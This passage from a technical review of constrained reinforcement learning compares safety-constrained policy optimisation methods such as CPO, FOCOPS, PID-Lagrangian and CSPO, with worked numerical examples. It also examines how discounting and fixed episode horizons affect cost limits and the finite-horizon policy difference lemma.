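In the first row, the constraint has enough slack for CPO to follow the reward alone. When the policy is at the limit, CPO stops changing the first parameter and uses the whole step on the second, with λ = 0.6 and ν = 20. When the policy is 0.8 over the limit, CPO can still bring it back to the limit in one step.

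At 1.5 over the limit, no step in the trust region is long enough, because the largest possible reduction is 1.0. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

The cost is still 0.5 over the limit afterwards, and the next update continues from there.

Since the linear and quadratic forms are approximations, CPO finishes with a line search. It checks the surrogates and the divergence at the full step, and shortens the step if any check fails. OmniSafe's code tries up to 20 step lengths. It accepts a step if the surrogate return has not fallen (a check it drops for recovery steps), the surrogate cost has risen by no more than the available slack, and the divergence is at most 1.5 times its target. If the policy is already over the limit, the cost check only requires that the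 surrogate cost not rise. All the checks use data from the old policy, so they can't detect that the new policy will visit a dangerous state more often.

### Why the limit is only nearly satisfied

Even if CPO solved its surrogate problem exactly, the new policy could exceed the limit, because the surrogate uses the old policy's states. The trust region bounds this error:

$$J_C^{\gamma}(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon_C=\max_s\left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\right|$$

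For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the values that Belouadah and colleagues use for CPO, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If the cost of a step is at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100. With a limit of 25, the bound is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.054. Because $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, one state in which the new policy is much more dangerous is enough to make the bound useless. The bound explains why small steps are safer, but it doesn't justify relying on a particular update.

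The bound also assumes exact values for the current cost and the cost advantages, but in practice CPO has to estimate both. A batch of 20,000 steps, the size used in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20. The average over 20 episodes then has a standard error of about 4.5, so a policy with a true average cost of 27 will appear to be under a limit of 25 in about one batch in three. In those batches, CPO would allow the cost to rise.

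According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, CPO's approximations often lead to infeasible updates, and the recovery steps waste samples. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, CPO still exceeded the cost limit of 25 at the end of training on two tasks. Its average cost was 33.3 on a task in which a simulated car presses buttons, and 26.9 on one in which a simple robot drives to goals. On the four-legged Ant, the average was 19.6, which is below the limit.

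CPO can include a safety margin by adding an extra cost to the original one. In the version that OmniSafe describes, a learned model predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and this probability is the extra cost. It signals danger before the first unsafe step, but its reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

### Cost estimates that are too low

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that the learned cost values are consistently too low and that this is a major cause of constraint violations during training. Averaging over many batches can reduce random errors but not a consistent bias.

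Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently off by 2 in either direction with equal probability. If an algorithm picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times in four and 12 otherwise. Its average is 9, which is below the true cost even though each action's estimate is unbiased. Similarly, a policy trained to reduce cost moves towards actions whose costs the network underestimates, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. To check for this bias, Gao and colleagues compared the estimates with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes, for CPO and for a Lagrangian method. The estimates were well below the true values for both methods in several environments.

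Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It then adds an "intrinsic" cost to states that resemble them:

$$c^{I}_t=\sqrt{\sum_{m\in N_k(s_t)}\frac{\xi}{\ell(s_t,m)^2+\xi}}$$

Here $N_k(s_t)$ contains the k stored states most similar to $s_t$ (k = 10 in the experiments), ℓ is the distance between compressed descriptions of two states, and ξ is a small constant. When the algorithm trains its cost network, it adds β times this intrinsic cost to the recorded cost. The algorithm raises β if the network's estimates are too low and lowers β if they are too high.

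Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six runs of ten million steps per method and a cost limit of 25. In their learning curves, MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was added to, with similar returns. Its cost estimates were also closer to the true values, and on the locomotion tasks its cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the return, and 5 led to more violations than 3, so the benefit doesn't come just from inflating every estimate. Taking the higher of two separately trained cost estimates also reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

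The theoretical case for MICE is weaker than the experimental one. Its bound on constraint violation is CPO's bound minus the expected discounted intrinsic cost, and lowering the cost limit would have the same effect. The method also shrinks β towards zero during training to make the cost estimates converge, which removes the improvement in the bound. The convergence proof assumes a table of values and unlimited visits to every state and action, conditions that a neural network in a large task doesn't meet.

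### Changing how the update is solved

A family of methods builds on CPO, keeping its surrogates but handling the constraint differently. Belouadah and colleagues give the formulas for many of them in a common notation.

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO, 2020) separates reward from cost. It takes the best step for reward within the trust region, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised limit:

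$$x=\eta H^{-1}g-\max\left(0,\frac{\eta\,b^{\top}H^{-1}g+c}{b^{\top}M^{-1}b}\right)M^{-1}b,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}$$

M is H if the method measures "nearest" by KL divergence, or the identity matrix if it uses ordinary distance. In the two-parameter example with the cost at the limit, the reward step is (0.12, 0.16) and the projection moves it to (0, 0.16). The predicted gain in return is 0.64, compared with CPO's 0.80, because the projection undoes part of the reward step. If the cost starts 1.5 over the limit, the final step is (−0.30, 0.16). Its length is 0.34, well outside the trust region of 0.2, so it may not restore feasibility as the linear model predicts. PCPO also requires the same computationally intensive calculations with H.

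First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids those calculations. It first ignores the network and asks what the best action probabilities would be in each state. If the current policy is feasible, the answer is

$$\pi^{*}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\nu}\right)$$

At the fork in the robot's route, the policy takes the short way with probability 0.25. The reward advantages are 3 for the short way and −1 for the long way, and the cost advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. With λ = 4, both exponents are zero and the policy stays the same, as it should if the limit is 0.25 crossings. With λ = 2 and ν = 5, the cost has less weight and the probability of the short way rises to 0.33.

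FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate these probabilities using ordinary gradients. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* reports that FOCOPS performs better than CPO while approximately satisfying the constraints. Imitation is the weak point, because a network generally can't reproduce the ideal probabilities in every state, and a policy close to a feasible one may still break the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, FOCOPS had the highest return of any method within the limit on HalfCheetah, but finished with an average cost of 30.8 on the robot's goal task.

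### Barriers and penalties

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO, 2020) puts the constraint into the objective as a logarithmic barrier:

$$\max_{\pi}\ L^{\text{clip}}(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\log\left(d-\hat J_C(\pi)\right)$$

$L^{\text{clip}}$ is PPO's clipped surrogate, and t controls how sharply the barrier rises. As the predicted cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. In the one-step example, action A has reward 1 and cost 0, action B has reward 3 and cost 2, and the limit is 1. The true optimum has return 2 and cost 1, while a barrier with t = 10 gives an optimum with return 1.9 and cost 0.9. Raising t to 100 brings the cost to 0.99 but makes the objective change much more abruptly near the limit, which makes optimisation difficult when gradients are noisy.

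The main weakness of IPO is that the logarithm is undefined for a policy that is over the limit, so training has to start from a feasible policy and stay feasible. Estimation errors make this hard to guarantee. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, IPO finished with an average cost of 34.7 on the car's button task.

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O, 2022) penalises only the predicted excess over the limit, like the repaired penalty in the one-step example:

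$$\max_{\pi}\ L(\pi)-\kappa\max\left(0,\ \hat J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

The penalty is exact, meaning any κ above the optimal Lagrange multiplier gives the constrained optimum. The method can also start from an infeasible policy.

κ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the best policy violates the limit. A large κ keeps the best policy within the limit in theory, but it creates a sharp kink in the objective at the limit. With κ = 20, the value that Belouadah and colleagues used, the slope of the one-step objective with respect to the probability of B is 2 just below the limit and −38 just above it. A small error in the estimated cost can therefore reverse the update and make it 19 times as large.

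### A multiplier that reacts late

PPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments, needs neither a barrier nor a fixed penalty. It uses PPO on a combination of reward and cost, and adjusts the multiplier as training proceeds:

$$\max_{\pi}\ L^{\text{clip}}(\pi)-\lambda_k\hat J_C(\pi),\qquad \lambda_{k}=\left[\lambda_{k-1}+\eta\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)\right]_+$$

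The plus sign means negative values become zero. The method is simple and needs only first-order gradients, but its multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it is still low when a violation begins and remains high after the violation ends.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each policy update changes the cost by 10(1 − λ). Pursuing reward adds 10 and the penalty subtracts 10λ, so the cost is steady when λ = 1. Training starts with a cost of 25 and λ = 0. After each measurement, the algorithm adds 0.05 times the excess over the limit to λ and then updates the policy.

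| Update | Cost, running total | λ, running total | Cost, PID | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 0.50 | 35.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 1.25 | 30.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 1.88 | 30.0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 2.06 | 27.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 1.72 | 25.0 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 1.02 | 23.8 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 0.30 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 17.7 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.97 |

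With the running total, the cost peaks at update 2, but the multiplier keeps growing until update 4 because the cost is still over the limit. By then the multiplier is twice its steady value, and it pushes the cost down to 10.8, far below the limit, which reduces the reward. The multiplier then falls to zero and the cycle starts again, with the next measured cost at 27.7, over the safety limit.

The last two columns show a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020. They treat the multiplier as the output of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With $\Delta_k$ as the excess over the limit, the rule is

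$$\lambda_k=\left[K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\left(\Delta_k-\Delta_{k-1}\right)_+\right]_+,\qquad I_k=\left(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k\right)_+$$

The integral term is the old running total. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising. With all three gains at 0.05, each term contributes 0.5 at update 1, which brings λ to 1.5. The cost then approaches the limit with only a small dip below it. Over the table, the total excess falls from 41.25 to 22.5.

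PID control can't prevent the first violation in this sequence, since it reacts to measured costs. It also has three gains to tune instead of one, and noise in the measured cost passes directly into the multiplier. Separately, Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy updates too large.

In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, PPO with PID control returned to the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, it took 9.3 training epochs on average, compared with 26.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. But on the robot's goal task, PPO with PID control had a return of 6.4, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. Better PID gains might have closed this gap, but needing different gains for different tasks is a drawback.

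Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO, 2023) achieves a similar damping by adding a quadratic term to the Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\pi}\ L(\pi)-\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\max\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}+\hat J_C(\pi)-d,\ 0\right)^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

The slope of this objective weights the cost by $\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\sigma(\hat J_C-d)\right)$, a multiplier plus a proportional term. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.2, the weight is zero at a cost of 20, 1 at the limit of 25, and 2 at a cost of 30. APPO therefore starts to penalise cost before it reaches the limit, and the weight grows within a single update as the predicted cost rises. Its weakness is that σ controls both the damping and the growth of λ. Belouadah and colleagues warn that this coupling can itself produce oscillation and often requires tuning for each task.

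### Adjusting for the slope of the cost

PID control and APPO respond to the size of a violation, but the same violation can require different changes to the policy. A tiny change in the parameters may remove it at one point in training but hardly affect the cost at another. Belouadah and colleagues' method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), accounts for this difference.

If the cost is over the limit by $\Delta$ and its slope with respect to the parameters is b, the shortest step to the linearised limit has length $\Delta/\|b\|$. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess at a time, because a full correction could overshoot when the estimates are noisy. This leads to an effective multiplier of

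$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,[\Delta]_+}{\|b\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For an excess of 5 and α = 0.3, the intended correction has length 0.15 if the slope has size 10, and 1.5 if the slope has size 1. Both corrections would reduce the cost by 1.5 if it were linear. The extra term is zero for any feasible policy, so it doesn't move the constrained optimum, and the ordinary multiplier can change more gradually.

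Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on five locomotion and four navigation tasks, with five runs of ten million steps for each method and a limit of 25. They set α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. On the robot's goal task, CSPO reached a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. The average time to recover from a violation was as follows, in epochs of 20,000 steps:

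| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID control | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot driving to goals | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Car pressing buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |

CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks and APPO on the other three. Faster recovery doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations of the limit. When the simple robot had to press buttons, CSPO averaged 104 violations per run and PPO-Lagrangian about 83. On HalfCheetah, CSPO's return was 2,008, well below those of FOCOPS (2,871) and PID control (2,798), which also met the limit.

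The evidence that CSPO improves on PPO-Lagrangian is fairly good, since setting α to zero turns CSPO into PPO-Lagrangian. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from adjusting for the slope. Belouadah and colleagues point to the comparison with APPO, which has a quadratic term without that adjustment, but APPO also starts correcting before a violation, while CSPO starts only afterwards. Running CSPO with the slope term fixed would be a cleaner test. CSPO also needs an accurate estimate of the slope, which they acknowledge is hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly.

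### Long-run averages

All these methods discount later costs, which is a poor fit for a patrol robot that should be as safe next month as it is today. Moving γ closer to 1 weakens the discounting but also loosens CPO's bound, which contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.999.

Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), which Agnihotri developed with Jain and Luo, removes the discount factor and limits the long-run average cost per step:

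$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0+c_1+\cdots+c_{n-1}\right]}{n}\le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of step t, and the limit d is now a rate. ACPO replaces the discounted share of time in each state with the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. It must then bound how far this distribution moves when the policy changes, without a discount factor to keep the effect of distant events small. Agnihotri's bound uses mixing, the process by which the robot's position gradually stops depending on where it started. ACPO combines this bound with a trust region, much as CPO does with the discounted bound.

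A long-run average gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. If a patrol robot has 50 collisions on its first day and none afterwards, its average cost is zero, so it meets any limit on that average. For a robot whose task ends after 200 steps, those early collisions would be the entire cost of the episode.

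## What a fixed horizon changes

When a task has a fixed length, the cost limit applies to the plain sum of the costs in an episode, so late costs count as much as early ones. The best action can also depend on how many steps remain, and the policy can visit a different mix of states at every step.

### Early and late costs

Suppose a robot spends 25 steps of an episode in a hazard zone, at a cost of 1 per step. Its episodic cost is 25, whenever those steps occur. Its discounted cost depends heavily on their timing. With γ = 0.99 and H = 200, the two extremes are

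$$\sum_{t=0}^{24}0.99^t\approx 22.2\qquad\qquad \sum_{t=175}^{199}0.99^t\approx 3.8$$

In a longer episode, the late costs almost vanish:

| Discount factor | Horizon | First 25 steps | Last 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 22.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 22.2 | 0.0012 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 24.7 | 9.3 |

The ratio between discounted and undiscounted cost depends on when the costs occur, so no single factor converts a limit on one into a limit on the other. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25 on the discounted cost, a robot could spend either the first 28 or the last 104 steps of a 200-step episode in the hazard zone. In a 1,000-step episode, it could spend the last 862 steps there. Raising γ to 0.999 closes most of the gap between the two costs for 200 steps but not for 1,000, and it also loosens CPO's bound on constraint violation.

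In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how well discounted advantages predict changes in episodic cost. In a simple task where the cost depends only on the agent's position along a line, they found relative errors above 1, meaning the error was larger than the change itself.

### The best action can depend on the time left

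In an example task with four steps, the agent starts in state s. The action "stay" earns 1 and keeps the agent in s. The action "go" earns 0 and moves the agent to state s′ with probability 1/2; otherwise the agent remains in s. Every step that starts in s′ earns 2, and the agent cannot return to s.

The next table gives the expected total from s after each action, assuming the best choices afterwards. Backward induction calculates these totals from the last step to the first.

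| Steps left | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Going is better with four steps left, because a successful move leaves three steps at 2 each, but staying is better with one or two steps left. Going first and then staying if the move fails is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. Always going is worth 4.25, always staying is worth 4, and picking each action half the time is worth about 3.90. No stationary policy, randomised or not, is worth more than 4.25.

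If the same task never ended, a failed move would leave the agent where it was, with the same endless future, so the best action would not change. That action is "go" when γ is above 2/3 and "stay" when γ is below 2/3. Over four steps, always choosing "go" earns 4.25 and always choosing "stay" earns 4, so changing the discount factor doesn't recover the missing 0.25.

In safety problems, time dependence often means taking more risk near the end. Pardo and colleagues describe a car behind a slow queue that has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision and ending the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and stays in place if it neither advances nor collides. With one step left, overtaking is the better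 choice. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.88 for overtaking at once and again if needed. A PPO agent that observed the remaining time learned to adapt to it, while standard PPO learned a fixed strategy that depended on the random seed.

Under a cost limit, the optimal policy can still depend on the time step. In the four-step task, let each step in s′ have a cost of 1, and let the limit be 1 per episode. Going at the first step and staying afterwards has an expected cost of 1.5, which exceeds the limit. The constrained optimum goes at the first step with probability 2/3 and never afterwards, for a return of about 4.33 and a cost of exactly 1. A stationary policy meets the limit only if its probability of going is at most about 0.38. Any such policy that sometimes goes earns less than the 4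 earned by always staying, so the best stationary policy is to always stay.

### Is an episodic optimum always time-dependent?

An optimal policy in an episodic task can be stationary. In a task with one state, where one action earns 1 at every step and another earns 0, always choosing the first action is a stationary policy and is optimal for every horizon. Agnihotri and colleagues are therefore wrong to write in the introduction to *e-COP* that in episodic settings "the optimal policy is always non-stationary and time-dependent".

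Pardo and colleagues had published a less trivial counterexample several years earlier. In their grid world, an agent has three steps to reach one of two goals, worth 50 and 20, and loses 1 point for each move. The best plan is to head for a goal if one is close enough and otherwise to stay put. They note that this doesn't require any information about time. An agent that starts three moves from a goal has just enough time, and after each move it is one move closer and has one step fewer left. The plan would be wrong for an agent three moves away with one step left, but an agent that follows it is never in that situation. A stationary policy can therefore have the highest expected return without choosing the best action in every state at every step.

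A weaker claim is true. With finitely many states and actions, an unconstrained episodic task always has an optimal policy if policies may depend on the time step, and in some tasks no optimal policy is stationary. Later in their paper, Agnihotri and colleagues say that optimal policies are "generally not stationary", which is close to this claim if "generally" means that exceptions exist.

The loss from using a stationary policy can be large. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, and each step after it loses 1. An agent that waits until the last step and then jumps earns 1, however long the episode is. In an episode of three or more steps, no stationary policy earns more than 0 on average. Pardo and colleagues say this is also true for two steps, but a policy that jumps with probability 0.5 at each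 step earns 0.25 on average in that case.

### Adding the time step to the state

A stationary policy is enough once the state includes the time step. The new state is the pair (s, t), each action leads to a pair with time t + 1, and the episode ends at t = H. A time-dependent policy for the original task and a stationary policy for the new one are then the same thing:

$$\tilde\pi(a\,|\,(s,t))=\pi_t(a\,|\,s)$$

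In the four-step task, the stationary rule "go in (s, 0) and stay in (s, 1), (s, 2) and (s, 3)" earns the full 4.5. The second part of each pair could equally well be the number of steps left. If the horizon never varies, the agent can also count the steps since the start of the episode.

The state doesn't need to include the cost so far if the limit applies to the expected episodic cost. Expected returns and costs depend only on the probability of each state-action pair at each step. For any policy that uses the full history, there is a policy that uses only the current state and step and gives the same probabilities. In state s at step t, this policy chooses each action as often as the original policy does, on average, in that state at that step.

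Adding time to the state and dividing the reward and cost of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ converts a finite-horizon problem exactly into a discounted one. Agnihotri argues that the finite-horizon problem is not a special case of the discounted one, because its rewards and costs can change over time. But when the state includes time, they are ordinary functions of the state. The division cancels the discounting, but with γ = 0.99 it multiplies the reward and cost of the last step by about 7.4 in a 200-step episode and about 23,000 in a 1,000-step episode. Numbers that large would make the conversion hard to use for training a network.

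Time also matters for learning values, even if the optimal policy is stationary. Suppose a robot incurs an expected cost of 0.1 at every step. Its expected remaining cost is 20 with 200 steps left and 1 with ten left. A cost network that doesn't receive the time as an input is trained on all these targets for the same state, so it learns an average of about 10.

Pardo and colleagues trained an agent in the grid world with Q-learning, which learns action values by bootstrapping, and did not let it observe the time. In most cells, the agent bootstrapped from the next cell two-thirds of the time and treated the other third as the end of the episode. By their formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 12, but its true value is 0 because the agent can't reach the goal in a three-step episode. Errors like this led the agent to head for the nearest goal even when it couldn't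 get there in time.

They also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an extra input, scaled from −1 to 1, on 19 simulated control tasks. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed similarly at first, but standard PPO later stopped improving on tasks such as Walker2D and Humanoid. With γ = 1, standard PPO often diverged drastically. An episodic cost limit is also undiscounted, so leaving out the remaining time does the most harm in the setting that matches such a limit. But these experiments had no cost constraints, so they don't show how much the extra input reduces violations.

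### The finite-horizon policy difference lemma

Discounted algorithms rely on an identity for the difference in expected return between two policies, which combines the states from all steps into one distribution. The finite-horizon version uses a separate state distribution for each step. Let $\mu_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy π is in state s at step t, and let $V_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected total reward from step t to the end of the episode, with $V_H^{\pi}=0$. The action values $Q_t^{\pi}$ and advantages $A_t^{\pi}=Q_t^{\pi}-V_t^{\pi}$ also depend on the step.

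On any run, the values in the following sum cancel in pairs, apart from the first and the last, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[r_t+V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t-V_0^{\pi}(s_0)$$

As in the discounted case, averaging both sides over runs of a new policy π′ with the same starting states gives the identity:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_t^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'_t}\left[A_t^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

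The same identity holds for episodic cost, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages. It differs from its discounted counterpart as follows:

| | Discounted | Fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of step t | $\gamma^t$ | 1 |
| State distribution | One, pooled over all steps | One for each step |
| Advantage function | The same at every step | One for each step |
| What removes the last value | $\gamma^t V$ tends to zero | $V_H$ is zero |
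| Factor in front | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | None |

The four-step task, without its cost, provides a check. Suppose the old policy always stays and the new one always goes. At the first step, going once and then staying is worth 4.5 and always staying is worth 4, so the advantage of going is 0.5. This advantage falls by 0.5 at each later step. State s′ contributes nothing, because both policies behave the same way there.

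| Step t | Advantage of going in s | Chance of being in s under the new policy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The products add up to 0.25, the difference between 4.25 and 4. The table also shows that the best change to the old policy is to go only at the first step, which gains 0.5.

Pooling the steps would give the wrong answer. The four advantages average −0.25 and the new policy spends an average of 1.875 steps in s, so the pooled estimate is a loss of about 0.47 instead of a gain of 0.25. Pooling works only if the state includes the time, because (s, 0) and (s, 3) then have separate advantages.

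The lemma doesn't remove the main difficulty with the discounted identity, which is that the algorithm has no data on the states the new policy will visit. In this example, the old policy is always in s, and using its state distributions gives a predicted change of 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 1 = −1. An algorithm that relied on this surrogate would therefore reject a better policy. So an episodic algorithm also has to keep its updates small.

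It also has to estimate the values. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a more general discounted identity, in which V can be any function of the state, not just the value of a policy. The cancellation also works for a fixed horizon if V is zero at the end. But with an inexact value network, the sum gives the difference between the new policy's return and the network's estimate for the starting state, which may differ from the old policy's true return.

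### Earlier versions of the lemma

Agnihotri and colleagues call their finite-horizon lemma novel and say that the earlier discounted and average-reward lemmas don't apply to episodes. Agnihotri repeated this in 2025. Their proof is correct: it separates the first step from the rest and repeats the process, which produces the same cancellation as above.

But the lemma was already familiar in the theory of episodic learning. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) writes out the cancellation line by line and introduces it as the standard proof. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), which studies the same kind of constrained problem as e-COP, calls the lemma well known and cites Cai et al. (2020) for the proof. It writes the lemma with action values multiplied by the change in action probabilities, which is equivalent because the old policy's average action value in a state is its state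 value. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) calls versions for H-step episodes "ubiquitous in the literature" and proves one that can start from any step. A related identity in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) compares one policy in two environments over a fixed horizon, instead of two policies in one environment.

The discounted lemma also applies with a fixed horizon. If the state includes the time and the episode ends in an absorbing state without rewards, the discounted identity has only H nonzero terms. Letting γ approach 1 then gives the finite-horizon lemma.

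Some discounted proofs do need more work to carry over. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* gives the example of a convergence proof that relies on the discounted state distribution giving the starting state a weight of at least 1 − γ under every policy. In an episode, a policy may have no chance of being in that state at a later step, so the episodic proof needs an extra argument comparing policies that agree up to a given step and differ afterwards. The resulting bound has the same form, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

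Policy optimisation for episodic tasks also predates e-COP, although Agnihotri and colleagues present their algorithm as the first, with or without constraints. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had already adapted PPO to undiscounted returns and time-dependent policies, with a surrogate objective that sums the predicted gains over all H steps. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) treats constrained episodes of fixed length. Both papers are mainly theoretical, so e-COP could at most be the first such algorithm in deep reinforcement learning.

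## Running discounted algorithms on episodic tasks

Most deep-learning experiments on constrained episodic tasks use a discounted algorithm and feed it measured episodic costs, which takes only a few lines of code. The algorithm then responds to the correct total, but it still uses discounted advantages to predict how each update will change that total.

### The usual adaptation

One cycle of training has five steps:

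1. Run the current policy for several episodes of at most H steps.
2. Add up the costs of each finished episode without discounting, and average the totals.
3. Subtract the limit d from this average.
4. Use the difference to adjust the multiplier λ. In CPO, which has no lasting multiplier, the difference becomes the constraint gap c.
5. Update the policy in a direction calculated from discounted reward and cost advantages.

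OmniSafe's code for PPO-Lagrangian takes the mean episodic cost $\bar C$ from the training log, updates the multiplier $\lambda$, and then updates the policy using the combined advantage $(A-\lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$. The loss for the multiplier is $-\lambda(\bar C-d)$, where $d$ is the cost limit, and the user can choose any PyTorch optimiser to minimise it. The choice matters because an adaptive optimiser such as Adam makes a first step of nearly the same size whether the cost is over the limit by 1 or by 50.

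Dai and colleagues write the prediction that results from this adaptation as

$$\hat J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

This looks like CPO's surrogate, but the first term is now an undiscounted episodic cost, while the second is still a change in discounted cost. Their sum generally doesn't equal the new policy's discounted or undiscounted cost. Dai and colleagues describe the same mismatch in Safety Gym, its successor Safety-Gymnasium, and Bullet-Safety-Gym. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) still trains value functions on discounted targets and evaluates policies by undiscounted totals, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25.

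The measurement in step 2 can be noisy. A quick-start example for PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* collects 2,048 steps per cycle, enough for only two complete episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average of two has a standard error of about 14. Including earlier episodes in the average reduces the noise, but those episodes came from older policies.

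### The discount factor and the end of the episode

For an episodic cost, the effect of γ depends on whether the algorithm bootstraps at the time limit, but designers often treat these as separate choices.

Suppose a robot stands still for 100 steps at no cost. A new policy moves it 1 centimetre towards a hazard at every step, and the cost of each step is the distance moved so far, in metres. The cost at step t is 0.01t, so the episodic cost rises by 0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 49.5. The discounted surrogate predicts the following rises instead:

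| Discount factor | Bootstrapping at the time limit | No cost after the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 26.2 |
| 0.995 | 398 | 35.7 |
| 0.999 | 9,990 | 46.3 |

In the middle column, the cost network bootstraps at step 100, so it learns the costs of a task that never ends, and the predicted rise is 0.01γ/(1 − γ)². In the last column, the future cost is zero once the episode ends. A centimetre adds the same cost wherever the robot stands, so using the old policy's states causes none of these errors.

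Raising γ brings the prediction closer to 49.5 only if the algorithm doesn't bootstrap at the time limit. If it does bootstrap there, a higher γ gives more weight to costs that the robot will never incur. With γ = 0.95, both predictions are far too low, because most of the extra cost comes long after the movements that cause it.

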